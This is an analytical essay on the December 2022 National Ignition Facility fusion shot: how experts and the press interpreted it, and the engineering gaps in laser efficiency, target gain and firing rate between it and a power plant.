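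That answer had been in doubt. NIF missed its first target date for ignition, 2012. According to the AIP report, a 2015 NNSA review could not determine whether the facility would ever achieve it, and many physicists thought the laser was too weak. Given this history, the scientific claim is substantial even if no power plant follows. *Gaining Ground in Nuclear Fusion* (Schirber, 2022) quotes a researcher outside Livermore, Jeremy Chittenden of Imperial College London, as saying that the shot proved the "holy grail" of fusion "can indeed be achieved". Matthew Zepf of the Helmholtz Institute Jena was less surprised, because he had considered a gain of one only a matter of time since the August 2021 shot.

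Daniel Jassby, a retired physicist from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, states both halves of this reading more sharply than Budil did. Opponents of fusion often cite him, and the campaign group Beyond Nuclear treats him as an authority on misleading claims about it. Yet in *On the Laser-Fusion Milestone*, Jassby (2022) calls the December shot and its two best predecessors "the most important episode in the seven-decade history of controlled fusion research". He thinks they showed definitively that at least one approach to fusion is scientifically feasible, and put laser fusion well ahead of magnetic fusion, which in his view had stagnated for 25 years.

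Jassby is just as definite that no such power plant will appear soon. He writes that NIF's laser turned about 0.5% of its electricity into light and fired at full energy once or twice a day, at targets that cost more than $10,000 each and took weeks to make. A plant would need a laser at least 10% efficient, several shots a second, and half a million targets a day at no more than 20 cents each. It would also have to clear the debris from each shot in a fraction of a second, and catch the blast in a curtain of falling liquid metal that carries off the heat and breeds new tritium. Jassby expected NIF to reach a target gain of 10 to 15 after its planned upgrade, but a gain of 100 would take a new facility with a 5 MJ laser, which nobody had seriously proposed.

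From this Jassby concludes, as he had before the shot, that fusion electricity is "likely unachievable in the next half-century". In a July 2022 letter to the journal Inference, a reader of his earlier essay replied that recent engineering progress might make fifty years too pessimistic. But the reader also rejected his preference for lasers, saying he didn't take their engineering problems seriously enough. That charge looks odd given his December list. The list also shows that two people can hold this reading and differ by decades, since Budil's estimate rests on much the same obstacles as Jassby's.

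### A weapons result

The physicist M. V. Ramana argues in *Clean Energy or Weapons?* (2022) that commercial electricity from fusion is probably unattainable within the lifetimes of most of his readers, but that the experiment "will contribute far more" to the US nuclear arsenal. He describes NIF as part of the "ransom" that the weapons laboratories received for giving up nuclear tests, and points out that it can serve that purpose without ever producing electricity.

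Ramana also explains why officials talk about energy at all. Large fusion facilities take decades to plan and build, and he thinks nobody would fund them for so long without the excitement that such announcements create. He retells a story from the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who once asked a senior official what Livermore's laser programme was for. The official said it depended on the audience: "One moment it's an energy program, the next it's a weapons programme." *El elixir de la energía eterna* (2023), an essay in Spanish, makes a milder version of the point. It says big laboratories have to publicise their successes to win political support and does not object to this in principle, but it argues that too much of the information about this success was slanted.

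The budgets support Ramana's view of what the government was paying for. According to the AIP report, the NNSA was spending $580 million a year on laser fusion and related methods for the weapons programme. For fiscal year 2023, the Department of Energy had requested $3 million to develop the same approach as an energy source. Schumer's remark about a future without fossil fuels accompanied news of $624 million for the programme, which he had secured in the defence bill. The December shot itself included some weapons work. Herrmann told the technical panel that researchers had used its neutrons to irradiate materials, which NIF had not done before.

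NIF's origins also fit this reading. Victor Reis, who helped devise the programme for maintaining warheads without tests, told Physics Today that after the Cold War "people were saying we don't need Livermore", and that the laboratory needed a big science project.

Officials were largely open about the shot's weapons purpose, so Beyond Nuclear International's *Was there really just a breakthrough, and if so, for whom?* (2022) pushes the argument further than the evidence allows when it calls clean energy a "conveniently benign-sounding cover story". Granholm mentioned the deterrent before electricity, and Adams said the shot would serve national security by improving experiments, making the deterrent more credible, and giving allies less reason to want weapons of their own. Makhijani, a long-standing critic of the weapons programme, gives the speakers credit for this openness. He writes in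 *Reflections on the thermonuclear ignition at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory*, for the research institute IEER, that "the primacy of the weapons functions was clearly noted".

A laser built for weapons research can still show whether a capsule ignites, and a power plant depends on the answer. The weapons origin matters because it shaped the equipment. NIF's builders had little reason to save electricity, so the 300 MJ doesn't show how much a laser designed for a power plant would use, which helps the optimists' case. But the builders also had no need for cheap targets, which hurts that case, because the hohlraum that worked in December may never suit a power plant. Makhijani thinks it has little chance of doing so.

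Ramana's strongest argument against fusion power is that funding it takes money from renewable sources that already work. He points to the 2050 deadline for net zero emissions set out in warnings from the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). This argument doesn't depend on weapons, and someone could agree with it while accepting everything Budil said.

Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University and another well-known critic of fusion hype, discussed the announcement on an episode of the podcast Into the Impossible With Brian Keating. His main work on the subject, *Sun in a bottle: The strange history of fusion and the science of wishful thinking* (Seife, 2008), appeared before NIF had begun its experiments, so it can explain his scepticism but is not evidence about the 2022 result.

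### The news coverage

Reports began to appear two days before the press conference. Google News lists a Fox Business headline of 11 December about a breakthrough in "limitless, zero-carbon" fusion energy. The next day, *New Scientist* asked only whether there had been a breakthrough. On the day of the press conference, *The Guardian* wrote that the result "could mean 'near-limitless energy'", and *The Telegraph* wrote that it "could bring limitless clean energy".

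The news stories mostly opened with Granholm's comparison. The Associated Press story, which Fortune (2022) carried, began by saying that scientists had "produced more energy in a fusion reaction than was used to ignite it". Scientific American's *Nuclear Fusion Lab Achieves 'Ignition'* described a reaction that "generates more energy than it consumes". Science News' *In a breakthrough experiment, nuclear fusion finally makes more energy* opened by saying that scientists had "finally managed to bottle the sun", though a caption beneath the headline correctly compared the output with what "the lasers put in".

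None of these headlines or openings mentions the 300 MJ, but several outlets put another warning near the top. *Scientists achieve a breakthrough in nuclear fusion. Here's what it means* (Greshko, *National Geographic*, 2022) has a subheading that says there is "still a long way to go". *The Energy Department Hails a Breakthrough in Fusion Energy* (Inside Climate News, 2022) includes "a few decades of research" in its subheading, beneath a headline about "a Net Energy Gain". Readers were therefore more likely to learn early that power plants were far off than that the facility had used about a hundred times more energy than it released.

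The reports that included the 300 MJ figure placed it at different points. Physics Today gave it in the fourth paragraph and commented that the yield was "just 1%" of that amount. Schirber's article for *Physics Magazine* gave it in the eighth, after saying in the first that a commercial reactor was "decades away". The AIP report gave it in the sixteenth. Among general newspapers, The Independent's *Nuclear fusion* (2022), a live blog with "limitless clean energy" in its headline, gave the figure its own entry and credited *The Washington Post* with pointing out the omission.

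Reporters framed one of Budil's answers in two very different ways, both fair to what she said. She said that a power plant was probably decades away, but not five or six decades. The same blog posted her answer under the heading "Laboratory director shortens expected timeline for commercial fusion energy" (Kilander, 2022), while the AIP report quoted the same words as evidence of how distant the prospect was.

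Criticism of the coverage began within days. Mecklin (2022), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, blamed the department's presentation for leading "even many serious news outlets" to focus on carbon-free electricity and pass over the weapons stockpile. *The Economist* told its readers to "Cool it!" and said in a subheading, which the blogger notaram (2022) reposted, that the results "bring fusion power little closer than it was".

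The dozen or so headlines and openings are a small sample, chosen because they were easy to find, and they don't show how many articles mentioned the 300 MJ further down. No published study appears to have measured the 2022 coverage systematically. Social scientists have paid little attention to fusion. *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* (2026) cites a review from the same year that found only 14 social science publications on it.

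Between 19 and 30 January 2023, five to seven weeks after the announcement, researchers surveyed 2,016 American adults (LLNL slides, 2024). *Americans' Views of Fusion Energy* (Gupta, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from this nationally representative sample. The University of Oklahoma's summary, *Americans Supportive but Misinformed About Fusion Energy's Promise* (2024), describes broad support for fusion but limited knowledge and frequent misconceptions. Respondents who associated fusion with fission, the process used in existing nuclear plants, supported it less, and "fusion energy" had more positive associations than "nuclear fusion". The university calls the study the first of its kind, so there is no earlier survey to show whether the December headlines changed people's views.

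### The fuel-gain episode of 2013

Nine years earlier, much of the press had already announced that fusion produced more energy than it used. On 28 September 2013 a NIF shot released about 14 kJ, 75% more than any shot before it. The laser had delivered 1.8 MJ, so the target gain was 0.0077, less than 1%. But the yield was larger than the energy that reached the fuel, and Edward Moses, then head of Livermore's laser programme, reported this in an internal memo the next day. *A muted milestone for the National Ignition Facility* (Kramer, 2013) quotes him as writing, "This is called scientific break-even."

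Moses used the phrase to mean a fuel gain of one, but its meaning has since changed. In 2022 the Department of Energy used almost the same words for a target gain of one. The December 2022 shot had a target gain nearly 200 times that of the shot in Moses's memo.

The story reached the public through the BBC's *Nuclear fusion milestone passed at US lab* (2013), published on 7 October. It said accurately that the energy released had exceeded the energy "being absorbed by the fuel". An excerpt in American Security Project's *Fusion News* shows that it also described the result as a step short of ignition and explained that much of the laser's energy never reached the fuel. Some other outlets dropped the qualification. Physics Today's *Confusion plagues fusion news from the National Ignition Facility in California* (2013) reviewed the coverage and found an Engineering.com headline that read "Fusion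 reaction produces net energy", while Fox News got the ratio wrong and then corrected itself later in the same article. NBC, *The Telegraph* and Ars Technica had it right. FuseNet (2013), a European fusion education network, collected more headlines, including one from the website Geek, "Nuclear fusion reactor produces more energy than it uses for the first time". The Science News headline of December 2022 was nearly the same but added the word "finally".

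Even the corrections contained errors. Clery (2013), in *Fusion "Breakthrough" at NIF?*, correctly told readers of *Science* that the laser had supplied far more energy than came out, but he described the milestone as a yield greater than the X-ray energy absorbed to implode the capsule. FuseNet repeated that description, although the table below it shows the capsule's outer layers absorbing up to 220 kJ, about 15 times the yield. The sources also disagree about how much energy the fuel absorbed. Kramer says about 4 kJ reached the plasma, while FuseNet says the shot absorbed 12 kJ, probably because one figure covers only the hot spot. The fuel gain was therefore about 3.5 or about 1.2, depending on the figure used.

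Clery blamed part of the confusion on a federal government shutdown, during which the NNSA told its laboratories not to speak to the press. The shutdown can't be the whole explanation, because by February 2014 it was long over and *Nature* had published the results, yet the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Matinee* (2014) still said that the energy produced "exceeded the energy put in to start the reaction". Granholm's definition in 2022 was almost identical, and both texts presented the achievement as a first. Ball (2014), in *Closer to ignition*, a draft of a story for *Nature*, avoided the problem in a few words by comparing the output with what "was absorbed by the fuel".

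The 2022 announcement rested on a far stronger result, because the yield exceeded the laser energy. Reporters who had rightly corrected the 2013 claim had less to correct. But anyone who had believed the earlier headlines could not have told from the new ones what had changed.

### Where the readings part

All the commentators accept the same measurements. They disagree about what a power plant would need, specifically about energy use, repetition rate, cost and time.

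Budil treats the 300 MJ as a feature of an old laser that a power plant would replace, whereas Gilinsky thinks it reverses the official conclusion. Budil and Jassby both say that a plant must fire far more often than once a day. Granholm described this as work for companies to start on, but Jassby described it as a set of technologies that barely exist. On cost, Jassby asks whether anyone can make a target for 20 cents, and Ramana asks whether governments would cut more carbon by spending the money on something else.

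The three readings differ most on timing. Granholm cited a goal of ten years, Budil expected a few decades of research before anyone could build a plant, and Jassby thought fifty years too short. If "a few" means three, even Budil's estimate runs past 2050, the IPCC's target date for net-zero emissions.

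## Crux one: the energy the whole facility uses

In this shot, the laser used the 300 MJ of electricity Budil cited to produce the official 2.05 MJ of laser light, and wasted the rest. Whether that waste is a problem for laser fusion in general or only for an old laser depends on where the energy goes and how much of it a better laser could save.

### From the capacitors to the fuel

About a minute before a shot, 3,840 high-voltage capacitors begin to charge. They discharge in 400 microseconds through 7,680 flashlamps, which work like the flash on a camera. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Power Conditioning* puts the electricity reaching the lamps at nearly 330 MJ per shot, or about 92 kilowatt-hours. The lamps shine on slabs of neodymium glass, which store some of the light's energy, and a weak infrared pulse collects that energy as it passes through. Each of the 192 beams enters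 the amplifiers with about 1 joule and comes out with more than 20 kJ, according to the laboratory's *Laser Configuration*.

About 99% of the electricity never becomes laser light. Flashlamps emit a broad range of colours, but the glass absorbs only some of them. Some of the absorbed energy turns into heat, and some stays in the glass after the pulse.

Crystals then convert the infrared light to ultraviolet. Livermore adopted this step because in the 1970s infrared beams drove instabilities in the plasma inside hohlraums and produced very energetic electrons. Campbell (2025), a former head of Livermore's laser programme, calls this failure the "infra-red catastrophe" in the talk *High Energy Lasers*. Ultraviolet light largely avoids the problem, but the conversion loses at least a third of the energy. The loss is greater for an ignition pulse because it starts with a long, weak section, which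 the crystals convert poorly. Sui and Lan (2024), in *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion*, put the penalty at about 30% compared with a pulse of constant power.

The table follows the December 2022 shot from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Energy | Compared with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the flashlamps | 300–400 MJ | – |
| Infrared laser light | 3–5 MJ | about 1% |
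| Ultraviolet light delivered to the target | 2.05 MJ | 40–70% |
| X-rays absorbed by the capsule | about 0.25 MJ | 12% |
| Energy in the compressed fuel | about 0.02 MJ | 8% |
| Fusion yield | 3.15 MJ | about 160 times |

About 1/150 of the energy in the capacitors reaches the target, and a hundredth of that reaches the fuel, so the fuel receives only one part in 15,000 of the electricity. Hurricane describes this as a deliberate trade in which inertial fusion "sacrifices energy for energy density". The 20 kJ in the fuel is roughly the food energy in a gram of sugar, but it is concentrated in a speck less than a millimetre wide.

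The figures for the infrared light and the fuel are less certain than the others. For the infrared light, Hurricane gives 3 MJ just outside the target chamber and Campbell gives 4 to 5 MJ, while 192 beams at 20 kJ each would carry 3.8 MJ. Estimates for the fuel depend on what they include. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) counts only the kinetic energy of the imploding fuel, 10 to 15 kJ, which gives a fuel gain above 250 for the same shot.

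The electricity figure also varies. Budil said about 300 MJ, Hurricane's slides list 300 to 400 MJ, and Campbell's list about 400 MJ. All are round numbers for a typical shot. They probably differ because they refer to different points of measurement, since the capacitors must store more energy than the lamps receive and may hold more than a particular shot needs. The energy in the capacitors excludes charging losses and the building's energy use between shots, so even 400 MJ may be too low for the whole facility.

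The range of 300 to 400 MJ for electricity use affects wall-plug gain less than the change in yield between shots does. The December 2022 shot had a wall-plug gain of 1.05% if it used 300 MJ and 0.8% if it used 400 MJ. For the April 2025 record of 8.6 MJ, the gain was 2.9% or 2.2%. Alexander, Benedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion*, give 1.6% for NIF's previous record of 5.2 MJ, which implies about 325 MJ of electricity, within the same range. They work for Pacific Fusion, a company building a rival machine without a laser driver, but their figure agrees with Livermore's own. The calculations below use 300 MJ, the value most favourable to NIF.

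### What a power plant needs

At a high target gain, the "+ 1" in the formula for engineering gain hardly matters. Dropping it leaves a simple product:

gross electricity per unit spent on the laser = target gain × laser efficiency × conversion efficiency

The inverse of this product is the recirculating power, the share of a plant's gross electricity needed to run the plant. Here it includes only the electricity used by the laser.

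With a conversion efficiency of 40%, the plant breaks even when target gain times laser efficiency equals 2.5, which leaves it no electricity to sell. The next table shows the results for higher values.

| Target gain × laser efficiency | Share of gross electricity used by the laser | Gross capacity needed to sell 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 100% | nothing to sell |
| 5 | 50% | 2 MW |
| 10 | 25% | 1.33 MW |
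| 20 | 12.5% | 1.14 MW |

Wurzel and Hsu give a rule of thumb that the product should be at least 10 for practical fusion energy, though they add that the real requirement depends on a plant's economics. The table shows why 10 is a sensible threshold. Raising the product from 5 to 10 cuts the gross capacity needed for the same sales by a third, while raising it from 10 to 20 cuts it by only another seventh. A plant with a product of 5 could still generate net electricity, but its owner would have to build twice as much capacity as they could sell.

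Wurzel and Hsu's 40% conversion efficiency already includes the extra heat from making tritium. A plant has to make its own tritium by surrounding the fusion chamber with lithium, and one of the reactions that do this releases 4.8 MeV. This raises the heat output by about 15%, depending on the design.

The reference plant meets the rule exactly, because its target gain of 100 multiplied by its laser efficiency of 10% is 10. It fires ten shots a second, each yielding 250 MJ, which produces 2,500 MW of heat. The turbines convert that heat into 1,000 MW of electricity. The laser uses 250 MW, leaving 750 MW for the grid. A real plant would sell somewhat less, because pumps and target production also use electricity.

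With NIF's laser efficiency, the same plant would use more electricity than it generated. Each 2.5 MJ laser pulse would take about 360 MJ of electricity, and the turbines would generate 100 MJ.

### How far short the shots fell

Target gain times laser efficiency equals wall-plug gain, because the laser energy cancels out. The rule therefore requires a wall-plug gain of 10, and dividing 10 by the wall-plug gain of a NIF shot gives the factor by which the shot fell short. Splitting that factor into target gain and laser efficiency shows how much of the gap a better laser could close.

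| | December 2022 | April 2025 | Reference plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser efficiency | 0.68% | 0.69% | 10% |
| Target gain | 1.54 | 4.13 | 100 |
| Wall-plug gain | 0.0105 | 0.029 | 10 |
| Shortfall in laser efficiency | 14.6 times | 14.4 times | – |
| Shortfall in target gain | 65 times | 24 times | – |
| Total shortfall | about 950 times | about 350 times | – |

If the shots used 400 MJ of electricity, the totals rise to about 1,270 and 470. In either case, between the two shots NIF closed almost two-thirds of the gap, and all of that progress came from the target.

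The split between laser efficiency and target gain depends on the reference plant's values. A 20% efficient laser would need a target gain of only 50. The April 2025 shot would then fall short by a factor of 29 in laser efficiency and 12 in target gain, but the combined shortfall would stay the same. An engineer can trade one factor for the other, within the limits of what lasers and targets can do.

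### The case for discounting NIF's laser

Before it built NIF, Livermore planned to tackle the efficiency problem with a later machine. E&TR's *Inertial Fusion Energy* (1994), an article in the laboratory's magazine, lists what fusion energy would need besides ignition: cheap high-gain targets, an efficient driver that fires many times a second, and a durable chamber. An Engineering Test Facility, to be built after NIF, would work on these. So when Budil said in 2022 that a power plant would use a different laser, she was repeating a plan almost thirty years old, and critics can't fairly call it an excuse invented after the shot.

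NIF's target gain was also meant to be modest. Campbell recounts that in the 1980s Livermore wanted a 10 MJ laser with a target gain of about 100. A National Academies review in 1989–90 rejected the proposal as too ambitious, and the laboratory settled for a laser of about a megajoule, aiming for ignition and a gain of about 10.

NIF's designers gave some thought to efficiency, although a weapons laboratory had little reason to save electricity. Each pulse passes four times through the main amplifier, which lets it collect more of the energy stored in the glass. According to the National Academies, the designers chose this layout partly to improve on a wall-plug efficiency of 0.2%, and partly because it was cheaper and more compact. NIF's laser is about three times as efficient as that, but it is still a flashlamp laser, and most of the loss occurs in the lamps and the glass.

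Two newer types of laser are designed to reduce that loss. Diode-pumped lasers replace the flashlamps with semiconductor diodes, which emit only the colours that the laser material absorbs, so less of the electricity turns into heat. They still have to convert their infrared light to ultraviolet. Excimer lasers use an electrically excited gas, such as krypton fluoride, that emits ultraviolet light, so they need no conversion crystals. Campbell names Inertia, Focused Energy and Marvel as companies working on diode-pumped fusion lasers, and Xcimer as a company working on a krypton fluoride laser.

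The efficiency of both types at megajoule scale is still a projection. The reference plant's 10% is also a projection, which Wurzel and Hsu expect for laser fusion but nobody has measured on a laser of NIF's size. In November 2025, Campbell's list of the work ahead for a fusion energy programme included building a "unit cell", one complete beamline of the kind a plant would duplicate many times, and demonstrating its efficiency and durability. Livermore similarly tested a single prototype beam, called Beamlet, before building NIF.

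Efficiency figures for prototypes need the same care as figures for gain, because developers can measure the output at different points. A diode-pumped laser that turned 15% of its electricity into infrared light, and 65% of that into ultraviolet, would deliver just under 10% of the electrical energy to the target. The electricity used for cooling and the weak opening section of an ignition pulse would reduce the figure further.

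Better flashlamp lasers are possible too. Sui and Lan propose a 10 MJ laser whose ring-shaped xenon lamps sit behind a fluorescent material, which shifts their light toward the colours the glass absorbs. Separate parts of each beam would amplify the weak opening section and the main pulse, so the crystals could convert both well. The design is a concept, and Sui and Lan expect these improvements but have not measured them.

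### Why target gain may be the harder factor

Even if laser builders fully succeeded, Gilinsky's objection would still hold, though it would be considerably weaker. If a 10%-efficient laser had driven NIF's best shot and turbines had converted the heat to electricity, the plant would have recovered about a fifth of the electricity it used to run the laser. The December 2022 shot would have returned about a tenth.

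The gap in target gain is partly due to how little fuel NIF's capsule holds. Even if all the fuel in the December capsule had burned, the target gain would have been only about 36. Deuterium and tritium release about 340 MJ per milligram, so the reference plant has to burn about 0.74 milligrams per shot, roughly 30 times as much as NIF burned in April 2025. If 30% of the fuel burned, each target would have to hold 2.5 milligrams, 11 times as much as NIF's capsule.

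Raising the burned share is difficult in itself. Campbell gives a standard approximation for its upper limit:

share burned ≈ areal density ÷ (areal density + 6)

with the areal density in grams per square centimetre. A share of 11%, about what the April 2025 shot achieved, needs at least 0.74 on this formula, and a share of 30% needs 2.6. The laser would have to squeeze a much larger mass of fuel to about three and a half times the areal density.

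NIF's record on strong compression is discouraging. In March 2023 Hurricane told an audience at Arizona State University that designs for very high gain had "not worked as expected", and that every breakthrough of the previous decade had come from low-gain designs. Materials seemed stiffer under pressure than the models predicted, which he called an unsolved problem. Simulations have also badly misled NIF's designers. The implosions of 2010 to 2012 were supposed to yield more than 1 MJ, but Kritcher's slides list about 2 kJ for that design.

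More laser energy would help, but the proposals for high gain require a lot of it. Sui and Lan think it would be hard for NIF to reach a gain of 30 to 100 with its present energy and layout. With 10 MJ, they expect a gain of about 30 from a hohlraum and about 100 from direct drive, where the beams strike the capsule directly. Jassby thought a gain of 100 would take 5 MJ. By these estimates, the reference plant's gain of 100 from a 2.5 MJ pulse is optimistic.

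Direct drive is attractive because it skips the X-rays. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that 6% of the laser energy reaches the fuel that way, compared with 0.9% through a hohlraum. But in their 2025 update, the highest published target gain for direct drive is only 0.02. That result comes from OMEGA, a much smaller laser at the University of Rochester, so the low figure doesn't rule out direct drive. Campbell, who used to direct the laboratory that runs OMEGA, finds the results encouraging when he scales them up to NIF's energy. However, he is extrapolating across almost two orders of magnitude in laser energy, and NIF's history is a reason to distrust simulations even when they extrapolate much less far.

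Some evidence points the other way. Hurricane's slides show NIF's gain measures rising about 5,000-fold in a decade, and target gain nearly tripled again between 2022 and 2025, while the efficiency of megajoule lasers stayed the same. This comparison somewhat favors the targets, because Livermore worked on them throughout and nobody had built a new laser of that size. Still, NIF reached a gain of one "within the next couple of years", as expected in the commentary that the American Physical Society (APS) published after the August 2021 shot.

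The rejoinder looks right on balance, though not by the margin that the factors of 65 and 15 suggest. Developers know a way to make lasers waste less electricity, and they can test it on one beamline. They can't test a target with a gain of 100 on a small scale, because ignition requires most of the laser energy.

### A wall-plug gain of one

If neither factor is enough alone, a milestone for fusion energy should depend on both. Wall-plug gain does, which is the best argument for Wurzel and Hsu's proposal to count a wall-plug gain of one as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment". They proposed this before the December 2022 shot, and explicitly ruled out a fuel gain or target gain of one.

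Their 2025 update is less emphatic. It adds a chart of target gain over time to recognise that NIF had passed breakeven, and drops the Kitty Hawk comparison. It calls target gain the most relevant measure for experiments of this kind, and says wall-plug gain "could be" useful once performance improves further. This is more a change of emphasis than a retreat, since you can learn little about a target's physics from a wall-plug gain of 0.03. Campbell compares ignition itself to the Wright brothers' first flight, as Livermore did in 2022.

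The names for this measure vary as much as the names for breakeven. Campbell's slides use "engineering gain" for fusion energy greater than the energy taken from the grid. Wurzel and Hsu would call that a wall-plug gain above one, and they use "engineering gain" for electricity delivered to the grid. A company using Campbell's definition could therefore announce engineering gain without having generated any electricity. Alexander and colleagues use "facility gain" and divide by the energy stored in the machine's capacitors.

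NIF will not reach a wall-plug gain of one with its present laser. That would take a yield of at least 300 MJ, about four times what the capsule in the December 2022 shot could have released if all its fuel had burned. With a laser that was 10% efficient, a target gain of 10 would be enough, which is less than three times the current record.

Pacific Fusion hopes to reach a facility gain of one sooner by not using a laser. Its planned Demonstration System would send more than 60 million amperes through a small metal cylinder, and the magnetic force would crush the cylinder and the fuel inside. Alexander and colleagues calculate that this would put stored energy into the fuel about 200 times as efficiently as NIF does. The machine would store about 80 MJ, so it would need a yield above 80 MJ, more than nine times NIF's record. Pacific Fusion's *Clarity and transparency on the path to fusion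 energy* describes that goal as on track. The forecast is based on simulations that the company has checked against experiments at 20 million amperes, a third of the current it plans to use.

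## Crux two: from one shot a day to ten a second

Power is energy divided by time, so calculating it from a yield in megajoules also requires a firing rate. If NIF repeated its December 2022 shot once a day, the fusion would release an average of 36 watts of heat. The 8.6 MJ record shot of April 2025, repeated daily, would average 100 watts, about what an incandescent light bulb uses. The reference plant fires 864,000 times a day and averages 2,500 MW.

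That is 25 million times the 100 watts that one record shot a day would average. The yield per shot accounts for a factor of 29 and the firing rate for a factor of 864,000. Even the 100 watts overstates NIF's actual output. The four ignition shots that Livermore reported for 2025 released 19.6 MJ in total, which averages 0.6 watts over the year.

### How often NIF fires

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) that NIF operates year-round and averaged 337 shots a year between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. At ten shots a second, the reference plant would fire that many in 34 seconds.

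People and maintenance limit this number as much as physics does. *National Ignition Facility Tops 400 Shots in Fiscal Year 2016* (2016) reported that NIF fired 191 shots in fiscal year 2014 and was on track for 415 two years later with the same laser. The rate has since fallen. The operators planned 380 shots for fiscal year 2023 but fired 311, and officials blamed the shortfall on ageing equipment and unplanned downtime.

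Few of these shots attempt ignition. Some measure the timing of the first shock waves or the roundness of an implosion, and others test materials for weapons scientists. NNSA counts two shots that achieved ignition in 2024, well under 1% of a typical year's total. There must have been more attempts than successes, but not by a huge margin, because Campbell says Livermore and the University of Rochester together carry out only about 100 implosions with frozen fuel a year. A review committee sees each proposal at least eight months before the shot.

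### Heat in the laser

Much of the electricity NIF's laser wastes on each shot heats its lamps and glass. Unevenly heated glass distorts the beam, and thick slabs take hours to cool. NIF fires only a few times a day because of this cooling and the time needed to set up each experiment, according to *How Inertial Fusion Energy Works*, an archived Livermore page. Better flashlamps would not solve the problem. The 10 MJ flashlamp laser that Sui and Lan propose would fire once every half hour, so even at a target gain of 100 it would produce only about half a megawatt of heat.

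A plant's laser has to waste less energy than NIF's and remove heat while it runs. Diodes help reduce the waste, and thin slabs with cooling gas flowing between them help remove the heat. Lasers of this kind exist, but those with high firing rates usually deliver little energy per pulse. The table shows average power, which is pulse energy times firing rate.

| Laser | Energy per pulse | Rate | Average power |
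|---|---|---|---|
| NIF, one full shot a day | 2.05 MJ | 1 a day | 24 W |
| OMEGA, University of Rochester | up to 40 kJ | about 2,000 a year | up to 2.5 W |
| Bivoj, a diode-pumped laser in the Czech Republic | about 150 J | 10 a second | 1.5 kW |
| Krypton fluoride laser, US Naval Research Laboratory | a few hundred joules | 2.5 a second | about 1 kW |
| Laser for printing computer chips | 1 J | 50,000 a second | 50 kW |
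| Reference plant | 2.5 MJ | 10 a second | 25 MW |

The chip-printing laser has by far the highest average power of the existing machines, but its power is still 500 times too low. A shot rate quoted alone can therefore mislead, because it doesn't show how close a laser is to driving a fusion target. SLAC, a national laboratory in California, reports that its lasers have fired more than 100 times a second for a decade, and that new ones at SLAC and Colorado State University will fire ten times a second (SLAC, 2024).

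No single beam has to carry 2.5 MJ, however. *Ignition and the Path Toward an Inertial Fusion Energy Future*, by Livermore's Tammy Ma (2025), says a plant needs kilojoule-class lasers with an efficiency of 10 to 20%. If each delivered 1 kJ, the reference plant would need 2,500 of them, and Bivoj's pulse would have to be about seven times larger, even before any losses in converting it to ultraviolet. If the plant used 192 beams like NIF, each would have to deliver 13 kJ, nearly 90 times as much as Bivoj's pulse. Heat has the clearest remedy of all the limits on the firing rate, although nobody has yet built a beam with both the energy and the firing rate a plant needs.

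### Damage to the optics

NIF sends about 7 joules through each square centimetre of its final optics, and Campbell says this damages them on every shot. OMEGA stays below the level that would damage its glass. GAO says OMEGA can fire about six times as often as NIF, both for this reason and because its experiments need less precise alignment.

A plant could also stay below the damage level by spreading its light over more glass. At NIF's intensity, a 2.5 MJ pulse needs about 36 square metres of optics, and halving the intensity doubles the area. But the glass would have to survive far more pulses than any fusion laser has fired. The reference plant would fire 315 million times in a year of continuous running. NIF would need more than 900,000 years to fire that many times, and it has had to lower its energy because of optics damage.

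Chip printing is again the best precedent. Campbell says the lasers in chip-printing machines have fired more than a billion shots and run up to 90% of the time. They show that an industrial laser can be that reliable at about a joule per pulse.

### Making and freezing a target

The capsule in an ignition target is smooth to 10 billionths of a metre. Its fuel has to form an even layer of ice at 19 degrees above absolute zero, which can take hours to days. Capsules rattle around in a pan while they are coated, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that this can leave the tungsten unevenly distributed. Changing a hohlraum's design can take several months.

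Livermore and Rochester together use about 100 frozen targets a year, and the reference plant would use that many in ten seconds. Ma expects a plant to need roughly a million a day. Building more of the present equipment would not be enough, because a slow process keeps more fuel in the factory at once. If each target held 2.5 milligrams of fuel and took a day to freeze, the factory would always contain more than a kilogram of tritium, which is radioactive and scarce.

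Designers therefore want to avoid freezing the fuel. In one approach, a porous foam shell soaks up liquid fuel, so no ice layer is needed. Campbell says printed foams could keep a plant's tritium stock below a kilogram, and he calls research on them critical. But foam may add a new source of unevenness to the implosion, so researchers still have to show that these easier-to-make targets can reach high gain.

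### Clearing the chamber

About 30% of the energy from a fusion shot leaves the target as X-rays and fast-moving debris. In the reference plant, that would be 75 MJ per shot, equivalent to about 18 kg of TNT. It would vaporise whatever faced the target. A tenth of a second later, the chamber would have to be clear enough for another target to fly in and for the laser beams to reach it. NIF has hours between shots, so it has never had to clear its chamber that quickly.

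One proposal surrounds the target with a waterfall of molten salt containing lithium and beryllium. The salt absorbs the blast, protects the wall behind it and carries the heat away, but it also adds vapour and droplets to the space the beams must cross. In November 2025, Campbell still listed "chamber reset time" among the challenges for a plant. Chip-printing machines clear away the remains of a tin droplet 50,000 times a second, but each laser pulse carries only about a joule.

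Firing less often would allow more time to clear the chamber between shots. Campbell considers rates from ten shots a second down to one every ten seconds. To produce the same power at the slowest rate, the reference plant would need 25,000 MJ from each shot, equivalent to 6 tonnes of TNT. A 10 MJ laser with a target gain of 100 could fire 2.5 times a second, leaving 0.4 seconds to clear the chamber, but each blast would be four times as strong as at ten shots a second.

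### Hitting a moving target

At NIF, an arm holds the target still at the centre of the chamber while operators align the beams to within about 50 micrometres. A power plant would have to inject its targets into the chamber. Ma gives a speed of 50 to 200 metres a second and says the tracking system must locate each target to within 25 micrometres. The difficulty is predicting exactly where the target will be and steering every beam there in time. Movement during the main part of the laser pulse is not a problem, because a target travelling at 100 metres a second moves only about a micrometre in that time.

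The target also has to survive being injected into the chamber. Accelerating it to 100 metres a second over one metre subjects it to about 500 times the force of gravity. Its frozen fuel then crosses a chamber whose walls may be several hundred degrees. A hohlraum would shield the capsule from this heat but leave more metal to clear away after each shot.

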